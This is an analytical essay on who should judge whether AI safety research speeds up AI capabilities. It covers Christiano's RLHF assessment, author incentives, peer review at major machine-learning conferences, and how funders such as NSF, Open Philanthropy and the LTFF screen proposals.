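The best-known case of a researcher judging the side effects of his own work is Paul Christiano's assessment of RLHF, which he worked on from 2017 to 2020. On 25 January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) why he still stood behind that work. He did not defend all RLHF research, and wrote that people should reject a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

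He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought somebody would almost certainly have developed it by then anyway. More generally, he expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities by accident, since there were few of them and they weren't trying to. He accepted that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion, but thought his critics mostly hadn't looked at the details realistically.

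A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. A defender replied that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. Others thought the free, convenient chat interface mattered most.

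The two sides then came surprisingly close to agreeing about the money. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. The defender accepted this and guessed that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, by one or two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, the effect would be less than a week. Not releasing ChatGPT might have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If the effect grows in proportion, the estimate of one to two weeks becomes three to ten weeks. The critic also worried about a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which an average would not show.

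The commenters looked for evidence in the products. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The defender knew of comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement in the newer model. But OpenAI might have changed other things too, including the data. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so it was a poor guide to what a model would be like without RLHF. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

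A controlled experiment would have settled the technical part by showing how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from RLHF. OpenAI could have trained two copies of one base model on equal budgets, one by imitation and the other with RLHF, then offered both through the same free chat interface and recorded which one people kept using. The 85% preference that Ouyang and colleagues reported doesn't measure this, because it compares RLHF with plain GPT-3 rather than with a model trained by imitation.

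Judging whether others would have developed RLHF anyway required evidence from inside the companies. In the discussion, a defender argued that John Schulman, whose team reportedly built ChatGPT, would obviously have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove a commercial obstacle. This is a strong objection, because if people would have listened to an argument against the work, their readiness to do it isn't a good reason to ignore that argument. Dated records of what Google and others were already trying would have helped settle how long RLHF would have been delayed.

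Another commenter objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it had achieved nothing for safety either. The reply was that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit. An author who discounts the harm because others would soon have caused it should discount the safety benefit for the same reason.

No experiment could have determined whether a few weeks matter. The participants could only have agreed on a threshold beforehand, and by 2023 it was late to do so. Christiano gave his critics a clear argument to attack, which is more than most authors do, but he was defending work he had begun almost six years earlier, when nobody could have run the decisive experiment because the models didn't exist.

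### What authors stand to lose and what only they can do

Authors have a reason to clear their own papers, because publishing a paper helps their careers and abandoning one rarely does. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a safety researcher noted a consensus in the field that people needn't worry much about advancing capabilities, since somebody else would do the same work within about six months. The researcher mostly agreed, but knew of nobody who had examined the question systematically. The consensus might therefore come from motivated reasoning by people who wanted to continue their research, strengthened by the lack of worry around them.

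An author's belief in a research agenda can be harder to correct for than ambition. Someone who has spent years on a method because it might prevent a catastrophe will naturally weigh a few weeks of faster AI progress against the chance of preventing it, and may sincerely overestimate how much the method helps.

Employers add their own pressure, since a company may profit from the side effect that its researcher is supposed to report. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have an incentive to discuss minor risks, or risks that don't threaten their own or their organisation's interests. Their figures don't show industry authors avoiding the question more often, though. The opt-out rate was 7% for papers with only industry authors and 11% for purely academic ones. However, the industry group had only eight opt-outs, and a company can afford help with writing a long statement with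 little content.

The case for self-assessment is that only the authors know which variants they dropped, whether the method also helped on tasks they left out of the paper, and what they would try next to make a model more capable. They can also act before there is anything to review. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, chose not to train a model against their mathematics grader. The researcher who described the six-month consensus had given up ambitious capabilities projects because of concerns about advancing capabilities, but others soon did each of them.

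But authors use this advantage only if they think about side effects early. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had probably written their impact statements near the end of the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement late. By then authors can change the wording but can hardly choose a different project. Academic authors also lack developers' private information.

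### Would a simple rule do better?

To limit motivated reasoning, Hendrycks thought researchers should simply aim for minimal capability side effects. In an exchange with Christiano, he agreed that the ultimate goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities. But he didn't trust researchers to pursue that goal by weighing the effects of each project, given the uncertainty, the competition between companies and the rewards for building stronger AI.

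Christiano preferred to weigh. In his version, a project that yields $S$ units of safety and speeds up AI by $A$ units has the value

$$V = S - XA,$$

where $X$ is the amount of safety worth giving up to avoid one unit of acceleration. He compared a project with $S = 1$ and $A = 0$ with another that takes similar effort and has $S = 10$ and $A = 1$. The second is better whenever $X$ is less than 9, but Hendrycks's rule would favour the first. Christiano thought that the rule would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety for very small delays. He estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects entirely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

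The rule might still be safer when an author applies it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project's true values are $S = 5$ and $A = 1$, and that $X = 8$. Its value is $5 - 8 \times 1 = -3$, so it shouldn't go ahead. An optimistic author overestimates the safety gain by half and underestimates the acceleration by half. The estimated value is then $7.5 - 8 \times 0.5 = 3.5$, so the project looks well worth doing. But if the rule allows at most 0.2 units of acceleration, the project still fails with the author's estimate of 0.5. The rule doesn't depend on the safety gain, which authors are most likely to exaggerate, or require a value for $X$.

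It still needs an estimate of $A$. If the same author decides that others would have produced four-fifths of the effect anyway, 0.5 becomes 0.1 and the project passes. Hendrycks and Mazeika did something similar when they left the efficiency box empty for Jiminy Cricket. Their speed-up was probably trivial, but a less scrupulous author could use the same words about a speed-up that wasn't trivial.

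Authors who define capabilities for themselves may also be tempted to pick a definition under which their own paper passes. Hendrycks counts general abilities such as reasoning and planning, but not everything that makes a product more valuable. He regarded honesty research as free of side effects so far. Christiano objected that confident falsehoods were a major obstacle to selling AI systems, so a method that fixed them would have a huge commercial effect.

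The rule also doesn't help when authors honestly test small models but miss a gain that appears only in large ones, as can happen with RLHF.

No study has compared authors who follow the rule with authors who weigh each case. The available evidence suggests that the rule is better at preventing authors from overstating a safety gain than at preventing them from making optimistic assumptions about what would have happened without the paper, or from testing on models that are too small. Authors who adopt the rule should choose their capability tests and the largest capability gain they will accept before they see any results. If they then argue that a gain above the limit doesn't count because others already had the method, someone else should decide whether that is true.

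## When peer reviewers judge

Peer reviewers are the obvious people to check authors' conclusions about their own paper. They know the field, they weren't involved in the work, and a conference usually follows their advice on whether to accept the paper. The leading machine-learning conferences already ask them about possible harms. But NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) don't ask whether a paper speeds up AI capabilities, and NeurIPS and ICML excuse authors from discussing many effects of that kind.

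### One paper's route through NeurIPS

Suppose the university team from the earlier invented example submits its training method to NeurIPS 2026. The method makes models safer and also reaches the same performance with 20% less compute. Item 10 of the required 16-item checklist covers good and bad effects on society. NeurIPS tells authors to mention any direct path to a harmful use, but they needn't point out that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake generators faster. A 20% compute saving has the same sort of indirect effect, so the team can leave it out. The guidance also lists greater efficiency among the ways to reduce harm, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet lists it as a possible capability side effect.

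The NeurIPS timetable gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to read the submissions. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality. In its handbook, NeurIPS reserves the highest overall score for papers with "groundbreaking impact" on some area of AI and no unaddressed ethical considerations. The compute saving would probably help the team's score. The main question about harm is broad: "Have the authors adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work?" NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms, and encourages reviewers to consider whether anything critical is missing.

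A reviewer can also flag the paper for an ethics review under any of eight headings, such as data privacy or environmental impact. The heading that comes closest to covering advances in AI capabilities as a side effect is "safety and security". Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, safety concerns whether a technology could foreseeably hurt people "through its direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". A determined reviewer could argue that faster AI progress fits that wording.

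The handbook gives reviewers another way to raise the issue. One of its examples of a clear ethical problem is a paper that doesn't discuss the "dual-use implications" of its method, meaning its harmful uses as well as its beneficial ones. Reviewers should report such a paper to the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees its reviews. But they would have to think of the side effect unprompted, and then fault the authors for an omission the checklist probably allowed.

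If the reviewer flags the paper, ethics reviewers read it, mostly between 6 and 20 July. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers and explained that they can recommend changes, but the main reviewers and chairs decide. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the conference, can reject a paper on ethical grounds. When that happened in the past, the authors received guidance and were invited to revise and resubmit.

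Few papers reach ethics review. According to NeurIPS, reviewers flagged 502 papers in 2023, 3.77% of submissions. The year before, they flagged 419 in the main track, and NeurIPS (2022) listed 103 of these as having no apparent ethical issue. A paper flagged for its effect on AI capabilities might also go to a reviewer with the wrong expertise. In 2021 NeurIPS had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in discrimination and bias for the 34 papers flagged on that subject, but only 47 with expertise in inappropriate applications for 52 papers. None of the seven areas of expertise it listed covered effects on the pace of AI progress.

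### ICML and ICLR

ICML's review form treats advancing capabilities as a merit. When judging a paper's significance, reviewers consider whether it advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". They also say whether the authors have adequately discussed "potential negative societal impact", and can flag ethical problems under six named headings or "Other". A reviewer could use "Other" for a capability side effect. However, ICML's *Research Ethics* says authors needn't deal comprehensively with risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". The university team could reasonably claim that exemption.

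ICLR has the shortest form. Reviewers say whether the paper may violate the conference's Code of Ethics and, if so, explain why.

The exemptions have a good reason behind them. Most machine-learning papers try to make something more accurate or efficient, so a question about general progress would apply to nearly all of them and mostly produce boilerplate, as the impact statements of 2020 often did. But a conference could ask the question only about papers that claim to improve safety. It could also ask for the model's scores on a general test before and after the change, instead of an essay.

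Reviewers can already ask for that number. NeurIPS lets authors include new results in their replies, and ICLR lets reviewers request extra experiments of limited scope. If the university team had tested only whether its models behaved better, a reviewer could have asked how the method changed the models' reasoning and coding scores. Asking this is probably the most useful thing an ordinary reviewer can do about side effects, and it requires no change to the forms.

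### Public before anyone reviews it

Machine-learning researchers often post a preprint before review ends. NeurIPS permits this and provides a format for it, because authors want to establish the date of their work and share it quickly. ICLR advises reviewers who come across a preprint of a paper they are reviewing to ignore it.

If the university team posts its paper on the day NeurIPS reviewing opens, developers will have more than five weeks to try the method before the main ethics review starts. At ICML in 2026, authors submitted papers by 28 January and learned the decision on 30 April. If ICML had rejected a paper because of a capability side effect, a preprint posted at submission would already have been public for three months.

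Rejection doesn't keep a paper out of circulation either. Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, looked for later versions of the approximately 1,260 papers the conference rejected that year and found 680 (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). A reviewer can get a paper's text corrected or deny it the prestige of a leading conference, but can rarely stop developers from reading it.

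A reviewer's objection can draw attention to a paper's method. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, so developers could read a reviewer's explanation of how the method would cut their training costs. At NeurIPS, the reviewer can instead raise the concern in a comment to the area chair.

NeurIPS also forbids reviewers to discuss a submission with outsiders, so they can't ask a friend at a frontier developer whether the company already uses the method. They can't ask a language model that the conference hasn't approved, either. These rules protect authors from having their ideas stolen, but they prevent reviewers from consulting the people who know most about what developers already have.

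Review can come early enough if the authors hold back their preprint until the conference has decided, but the conference can't stop them from posting a paper it has rejected.

### Two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested whether its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the program chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

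Cortes and Lawrence traced much of this to differences of opinion between individual reviewers. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j},$$

where $f_i$ is the part of the judgement that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous this reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, the personal part therefore made up

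$$\frac{1.27}{1.28 + 1.27} \approx 50\%$$

of the variation in scores.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The conference was much larger by then, but *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports much the same result. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and rerunning the whole process would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

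The 2021 experiment also recorded ethics flags, which are closer to a judgement about side effects. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers received a flag from both. To compare flags with decisions to accept, let $D$ be the share of papers on which the committees disagreed and $D_{\text{chance}}$ the share expected if each had handed out the same number of acceptances or flags at random. Then

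$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

is 1 if the committees always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance.

| Decision | Papers | Disagreement | Disagreement expected by chance | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 166 | 25.9% | 38.7% | 0.33 |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 882 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 0.34 |
| Flag for ethics or not, 2021 | 882 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 0.11 |

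The committees disagreed about whether to flag only 4.4% of papers for ethics, because they flagged very few. Of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged, the other committee did not flag 39. If every flag was justified, each committee caught only about one in seven of the problem papers that the other found. If a quarter of the flags were false alarms, roughly as in 2022, each still caught fewer than one in five. An overlap of three papers is too small for a precise estimate, but the absence of a flag from one committee is clearly weak evidence that a paper has no ethical problem.

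Neither experiment covered capability side effects, so applying these results to them is an inference. Reviewers would probably agree about side effects less often than about acceptance. When deciding what to accept, they have practice, written criteria and a rough idea of how many papers the conference wants. For side effects they have no agreed threshold, and part of the answer depends on what companies have kept private. Asking every reviewer directly about side effects might still work better than ethics flags, which depend on somebody noticing a problem unprompted. Reviewers would also likely agree more often on whether a general test score rose than on whether rivals would soon have found the same method.

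Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the reviewers were right. As Cortes and Lawrence pointed out, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would be consistent but wrong. Likewise, if no reviewer thinks about side effects, they will all agree that there are none.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Rejected papers with higher scores did tend to be cited more. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out the best. A safety paper's effect on capabilities depends partly on how many people take up its method, and the scores didn't predict uptake, as measured by citations, among accepted papers. But reviewers weren't trying to forecast citations,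 and citations are a poor measure of what companies adopt.

### What reviewers stand to gain

NeurIPS doesn't let people review papers by anyone who has shared an employer with them in the last three years, and part-time consulting counts as employment. They also can't review papers by relatives, close friends, their doctoral advisers or students, or recent co-authors. Reviewers decide for themselves whether to declare other conflicts.

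The list covers ties to a paper's authors, but the conflicts that matter for side effects often come from a reviewer's stake in the method. An OpenAI employee couldn't review an OpenAI paper but could review the university team's, even though OpenAI would benefit if a method that saves 20% of compute became public. The list also leaves out a professor whose lab depends on a grant from a frontier developer.

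A reviewer's own research can bias their verdict in either direction. A reviewer with a competing safety method could exaggerate how much the paper advances capabilities to get it rejected, and the area chair might struggle to tell this from honest concern. A reviewer who works on the same kind of method has a reason to clear the paper, since the same objection would apply to their own next submission.

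Double-blind review makes it harder for reviewers to favour friends or famous institutions, but it also hides the authors' interests. When authors describe their paper's effect on capabilities as negligible, a reviewer might want to know whether a company that sells the resulting model paid for the work. NeurIPS collects statements of funding and competing interests covering the previous 36 months, but only for the final version of an accepted paper, after reviewers have made their recommendations.

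The ethics review's two chairs for 2026 also work in industry, at Microsoft Research and Intel. An outsider therefore shouldn't assume that ethics review is independent of the companies that profit from faster AI, though the chairs' jobs don't show that they favour their employers.

### What reviewers can't see

An ordinary reviewer has no access to most of the private facts that could change the verdict. Reviewers are volunteers, and *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even reconstructing how a paper's experiments fit together takes more effort than they can realistically give. They can't test the method on a frontier model or expect the authors to do so, and NeurIPS reminds them that authors may lack the computing power for significant new experiments at short notice.

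A reviewer who works at a frontier developer may know that the company already uses a paper's method, but can hardly say so in a review without revealing a trade secret. The reviewer could give the paper a low score for originality without saying why, but the area chair might well discount that score if academics who had never seen the method before gave higher ones.

Reviewers are better at judging what was already public, because they compare each paper with earlier work to decide whether it is original. But conference rules on credit can make that comparison a misleading guide to side effects. NeurIPS generally treated work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous and wouldn't reject a submission for resembling it. ICLR doesn't require authors to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints. These rules are fair to authors who made the same discovery independently.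 But if another group posted the same method in April, the university team's paper would give developers almost nothing new, even though reviewers could still treat it as original.

### A panel with confidential access

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a way for reviewers to examine private evidence. It addresses cases where companies publish a claim that a model is safe enough to release, but withhold the test questions, scoring rules or model that an outsider would need to check it. Authors would have to publish this material or, if publication would be dangerous, show it to a confidential panel. If they could do neither, they would have to weaken their claim.

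The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They could be academics with no funding from a frontier developer in the previous 24 months, staff of government AI safety institutes, or researchers from independent evaluation organisations such as METR. People from industry could advise on a paper when no member had the expertise, but couldn't vote.

Panel members would step aside if they had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years, had received money from the submitting organisation in the past 24 months, owned a significant amount of its shares, or had close family working there. They would read the material in a secure system, run by a host such as a government institute, that logged who opened what and allowed no local copies. The host would know who had submitted the paper but wouldn't tell the panel. The panel would then state, in 200 to 500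 words published with the paper, whether the evidence was adequate and who had stepped aside.

These rules are much stricter than the ones for ordinary reviewers, but they leave gaps. An evaluation organisation would qualify as long as no single developer supplied most of its money, so one that received 45% from OpenAI and 45% from Anthropic could take part. The rules also cover only past funding, so they wouldn't exclude a member who hopes to work for a developer next year, or one who has spent a decade promoting a rival approach to safety.

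As designed, the panel would review claims that a frontier model is safe enough or that its developer has adequately reduced a risk. It wouldn't see the university team's paper, which improves a small model's behaviour and happens to save compute. To include such papers, NeurIPS would have to add a separate rule, such as sending the panel any safety paper whose method raises a general test score or reduces training costs by more than a set amount.

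The panel could then do a good job of checking one part of the verdict, whether a company's paper left out a capability gain. Members could examine the company's unpublished test results, including runs on larger models. Ordinary reviewers can't see these results, but companies might show them to the panel because they would stay confidential.

The panel would have much more trouble working out what developers already had. The authors can hand over only their own material. Another developer with an overlapping trick, as in the earlier example, hasn't submitted anything to NeurIPS and has no duty to help. An adviser who works for that developer might know about the trick but would need permission to reveal it. The panel also wouldn't know who wrote a paper, so it couldn't easily ask whether the authors' own company had used the method for years.

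The proposed timing works better for reviewing safety claims than for reviewing side effects. The panel would meet after the initial reviews and again after the authors had revised the paper. If it found that a company had overstated a model's safety, a correction would still help regulators and customers who relied on the claim. But the panel's verdict would come too late if the paper described a cheaper training method and was already out as a preprint. To review side effects in time, the panel would need to receive papers before they were posted anywhere, which NeurIPS does not currently require.

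The published statement would need to change too. If a panel of experts publicly announced that it had found a large capability gain, every developer would know which paper to read first. The panel could give its verdict privately to the authors and the program chairs, and publish its reasons later. But then outsiders couldn't check the panel's work when it mattered most.

The time and money required would limit the panel to a small number of papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a pilot with at most five papers would take 200 to 300 hours of members' time, or 40 to 60 hours per paper, and they expect the host to pay for the secure system. Judging from the 2023 flagging figures, NeurIPS received about 13,300 submissions that year. If 1% of that many papers needed the panel, its members would spend 5,300 to 8,000 hours on them.

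For less dangerous material, they would allow one suitable member to review a paper alone. At about eight hours a paper, this would cut the total to roughly 1,100 hours. But a single reader's verdict is much less reliable, because so much of it is personal opinion. A conference could use single readers to find the papers with a measured capability gain and keep the full panel for those that aren't public yet.

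## When funders judge

A funder decides before the paper is written, so it can refuse to pay for the work or ask for a different experiment while the plan is still easy to change. By the time a conference reviewer reads the paper, developers may have been reading the preprint for weeks.

Funders also see proposals from many teams at once. If three groups independently propose the same training method, somebody will probably develop it soon whatever the funder decides. A single author has no way of getting this evidence about what would happen without their work.

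A funder has only a plan to judge. The method doesn't exist yet, so nobody can compare a model's scores before and after using it.

Refusing a grant doesn't always stop the work, and it can have side effects. In 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports AI safety researchers among others, suspected that researchers were going to Anthropic because grants were scarce. The manager knew people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a secure job close to safety work. The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps by accident.

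Suppose, then, that a safety project would advance capabilities by $a$, and that its author would advance them by $10a$ in a capabilities job. If refusing the grant raises the author's chance of taking such a job by $p$, the refusal speeds up capabilities overall when

$$10a \times p > a, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.1.$$

The real threshold is higher, because the company could have hired someone else. Still, a funder that counts only the side effects of the projects it supports will reject too many proposals.

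### The NSF clause

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, has the clearest written rule. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023) offered $20 million over two years, with two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded projects whose safety benefit would come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

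The forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* quoted this clause when it announced the programme. One forum reader thought the clause excluded all research with large capability side effects. Another objected that it excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent. On the second reading, NSF could still fund a project that made models more aware of their own situation, or a tool for understanding models, even if the tool helped capabilities more than safety.

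The narrower reading fits the words better. Split a project's safety gain into the part that comes through better standard performance and the part that doesn't:

$$\Delta s = \Delta s_{\text{performance}} + \Delta s_{\text{direct}}.$$

If "primarily" means more than half, NSF excludes a project when $\Delta s_{\text{performance}} > \Delta s_{\text{direct}}$. The test doesn't include the capability gain $\Delta g$. The hypothetical university team from earlier, whose training method improves behaviour and also saves 20% of compute, would pass because the compute saving isn't what makes its models safer. A team that made a crop-disease classifier slightly more accurate, and safer only for that reason, would fail, even though no frontier developer would care about the result.

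So if funders used the clause to test for capability side effects, it would clear some research that has them and flag some that doesn't. But it does work well for stopping researchers from presenting ordinary performance work as safety research.

NSF also required every applicant to write four sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and how the team would validate it. None of these sections had to cover what else the method might improve. A program officer, usually advised by three to ten outside experts, then recommended which proposals to fund. According to the GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, the first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. The winners NSF announced include a Harvard project on mathematical safeguards for generative AI. The list of winners doesn't show how many proposals the clause kept out, or whether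 reviewers ever applied it to a side effect. NSF has since archived the call.

### What other funders ask

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million through its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which is now closed. A separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 areas of technical AI safety (TAIS) research. Neither document has a rule about research that advances capabilities as a side effect.

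Two of its narrower rules come close. For research on inputs that make models misbehave, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a bad goal, not cases where it makes a mistake. It expected developers to fix the mistakes anyway as they made their models more capable. This rule excludes some work that would also improve products, much as the NSF clause does.

Open Philanthropy's other rule covered research on small models that do more of their reasoning in writing, where people can read it. Applicants had to go further in this direction than companies already had a commercial reason to go. A grant officer who applied that rule to every proposal would have to ask what developers were going to build without the grant, which is one of the hardest parts of judging a side effect. But Open Philanthropy wrote the rule only for this research area, where it also required applicants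 to make models much stronger when they reason at length.

Elsewhere in the guide, capability counts in a proposal's favour. Applicants with entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems had a better chance if their approach might compete with today's language models on compute efficiency. This is sensible because developers are unlikely to adopt a safe design that costs far more. But it also means the funder was looking for a property that would worry someone judging the work's side effects.

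The Alignment Project is a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a team able to deliver. None covers whether the research might also advance AI capabilities. The feasibility criterion includes "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but in a sentence about whether the project is technically and logistically realistic. Each of the fund's backers could also score applications by its own criteria, so one might have considered effects on capabilities without applicants knowing.

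The fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. It is closed to applications and unlikely to run in a similar form in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

The LTFF's managers have talked about side effects more openly than the other funders. They have described scoring each proposal from −5 to +5, where 0 means no impact, so they can mark a project down for advancing capabilities and even judge it harmful overall.

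### One proposal under two rules

Suppose a university team wants to use interpretability to find "noise" in a language model, meaning parameters that contribute nothing useful. Removing the noise should raise the model's test scores. Designers might also learn from the findings which parts of the model waste capacity, and use that to design a better architecture. The team argues that its work improves safety because evaluators would see the most a model can do, including anything dangerous.

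NSF would probably exclude this project because its safety benefit depends on the model scoring higher. A generous reviewer could disagree, since NSF also expressed interest in "methods for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". But Open Philanthropy listed almost exactly this project under one of its favourite topics. It suggested that removing noise could improve performance and described a strong version of such work as "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation". The team would only have to compare its method with the best methods that don't look inside the model.

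Suppose the team keeps every experiment but changes the stated purpose to inspecting the parameters for unexpected behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

| Stated purpose | NSF | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Raise scores so that evaluators see what the model can do | Probably excluded | In a favourite area |
| Find unexpected behaviour that testing misses | In scope, with a precise safety claim and a plan to validate it | In the same area, if it beats or adds to other methods |

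The NSF's verdict changes even though the experiments, and therefore any better architecture they inspire, stay the same. An applicant who understands the clause can satisfy it by rewriting a paragraph. Open Philanthropy had no reason to exclude the first version, so its verdict hardly changes.

The LTFF's score can at least take the architecture into account. To use invented numbers, one manager might give the project +3 for safety and −4 for its effect on capabilities, and reject it at −1. Another might think designers would soon find the same waste anyway, subtract only 1, and fund it at +2. The decision then depends on a guess about how soon designers would find the waste without the project, and nobody outside the fund can see that guess.

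In 2025, a critic who had spent five years running public grant competitions for homelessness services proposed that AI safety funders publish what they score and how many points each item is worth. A grant officer could override the total by explaining why in writing. The critic, who had led a policy group that relied on donors in the field, was mainly complaining about AI policy grants, but the proposal would also work well for side effects on capabilities. If the score sheet listed these separately, two officers who disagreed about the noise project could see that they agreed about its safety benefit and differed only about what designers would find without it.

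### When the same mistake runs through many grants

In 2023 a potential donor told the LTFF that they were holding back $300,000–400,000 because they feared AI safety funding was advancing capabilities. A fund manager replied that they couldn't promise a donation would do more good than harm. The manager doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60–70% likely to do so, and said the most obvious way for a grant to backfire was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The manager thought the LTFF was more careful about this than most other large funders in its circle, but that a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding side effects could do better.

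The manager hoped that many slightly favourable bets would add up to a reliable gain, but warned that a fund's bets tend to share one view of the world and can go wrong together. Let each of $n$ grants have an average value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two. The standard deviation of the average grant is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

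If a grant's value follows a normal distribution with $\mu = 0.2\sigma$, the grant has a 58% chance of doing more good than harm. Together, 100 such grants have a 98% chance if they are independent, but only about a 67% chance if their values have a correlation of 0.2. With that correlation, making more grants of the same kind would barely raise the chance.

A funder is likely to repeat its mistakes about side effects. If its staff underestimate how much RLHF helps companies sell chatbots, they will make the same mistake about every RLHF proposal they read. Seeing many proposals doesn't correct this unless the funder later checks what its grants did. The LTFF manager admitted that the fund hadn't tracked harmful effects well and couldn't name its ten worst grants, though it was working on this.

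Another LTFF manager said that when people in the AI safety community had advanced capabilities, nearly all of them had been trying to. The one exception they named was a few people who did early applied work on RLHF. If that is right, a funder can avoid most of the harm by refusing projects that openly aim at capabilities. But the harm from one exception as large as RLHF could outweigh the good done by many harmless grants.

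### Stanford makes the money wait

Stanford University has tried a stronger arrangement, in which researchers must go through an ethics review before they receive their grant. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) described its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. Applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university wrote a statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields read the statement and could ask for changes before the programme released the money.

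The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and whether the data was representative. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all the researchers were willing to go through it again. They also wanted more guidance on how to think through these issues.

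These answers are encouraging, since many of the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 came too late to change a project. But the answers are the researchers' own impressions. A team that added a sentence about data and a team that dropped a dangerous experiment could both say the review had influenced them. The study also had no comparison group of similar, unreviewed projects, and the panel wasn't looking for effects on the pace of AI progress.

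Careful authors might set their capability tests and limits in advance without being asked, but a funding panel could make this a condition of funding and also require the team to say what it will do if the result exceeds the limit. The funder then wouldn't need to predict the result, only to make sure that the team measures it.

A funder that pays in instalments can enforce such a condition for longer. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after grant holders report on their milestones, and it could make a before-and-after capability test one of those milestones. But the funder loses leverage as it pays out the grant. If researchers discover a way to save compute in the eleventh month of a one-year project with twelve equal payments, the funder has at most two payments left to withhold, or 17% of the grant.

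By then it matters more whether the funder can delay publication. The UK AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would decide on publication restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of its money. A funder that wants to review drafts for side effects should require this review in the grant agreement, because a team has little reason to agree to it after receiving its last payment. Rules for risky biology research go further and divide such duties among the researcher, the institution and the funder.

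### Who reads the proposals

Grant officers' technical knowledge varies widely. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for proposals on more transparent architectures, partly because "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". This gap is worrying when judging side effects, because a new architecture is one of the few kinds of safety work that could change how developers build every later model. A high bar reduces the number of mistakes, but it doesn't help an officer tell which of the proposals that clear it would advance capabilities.

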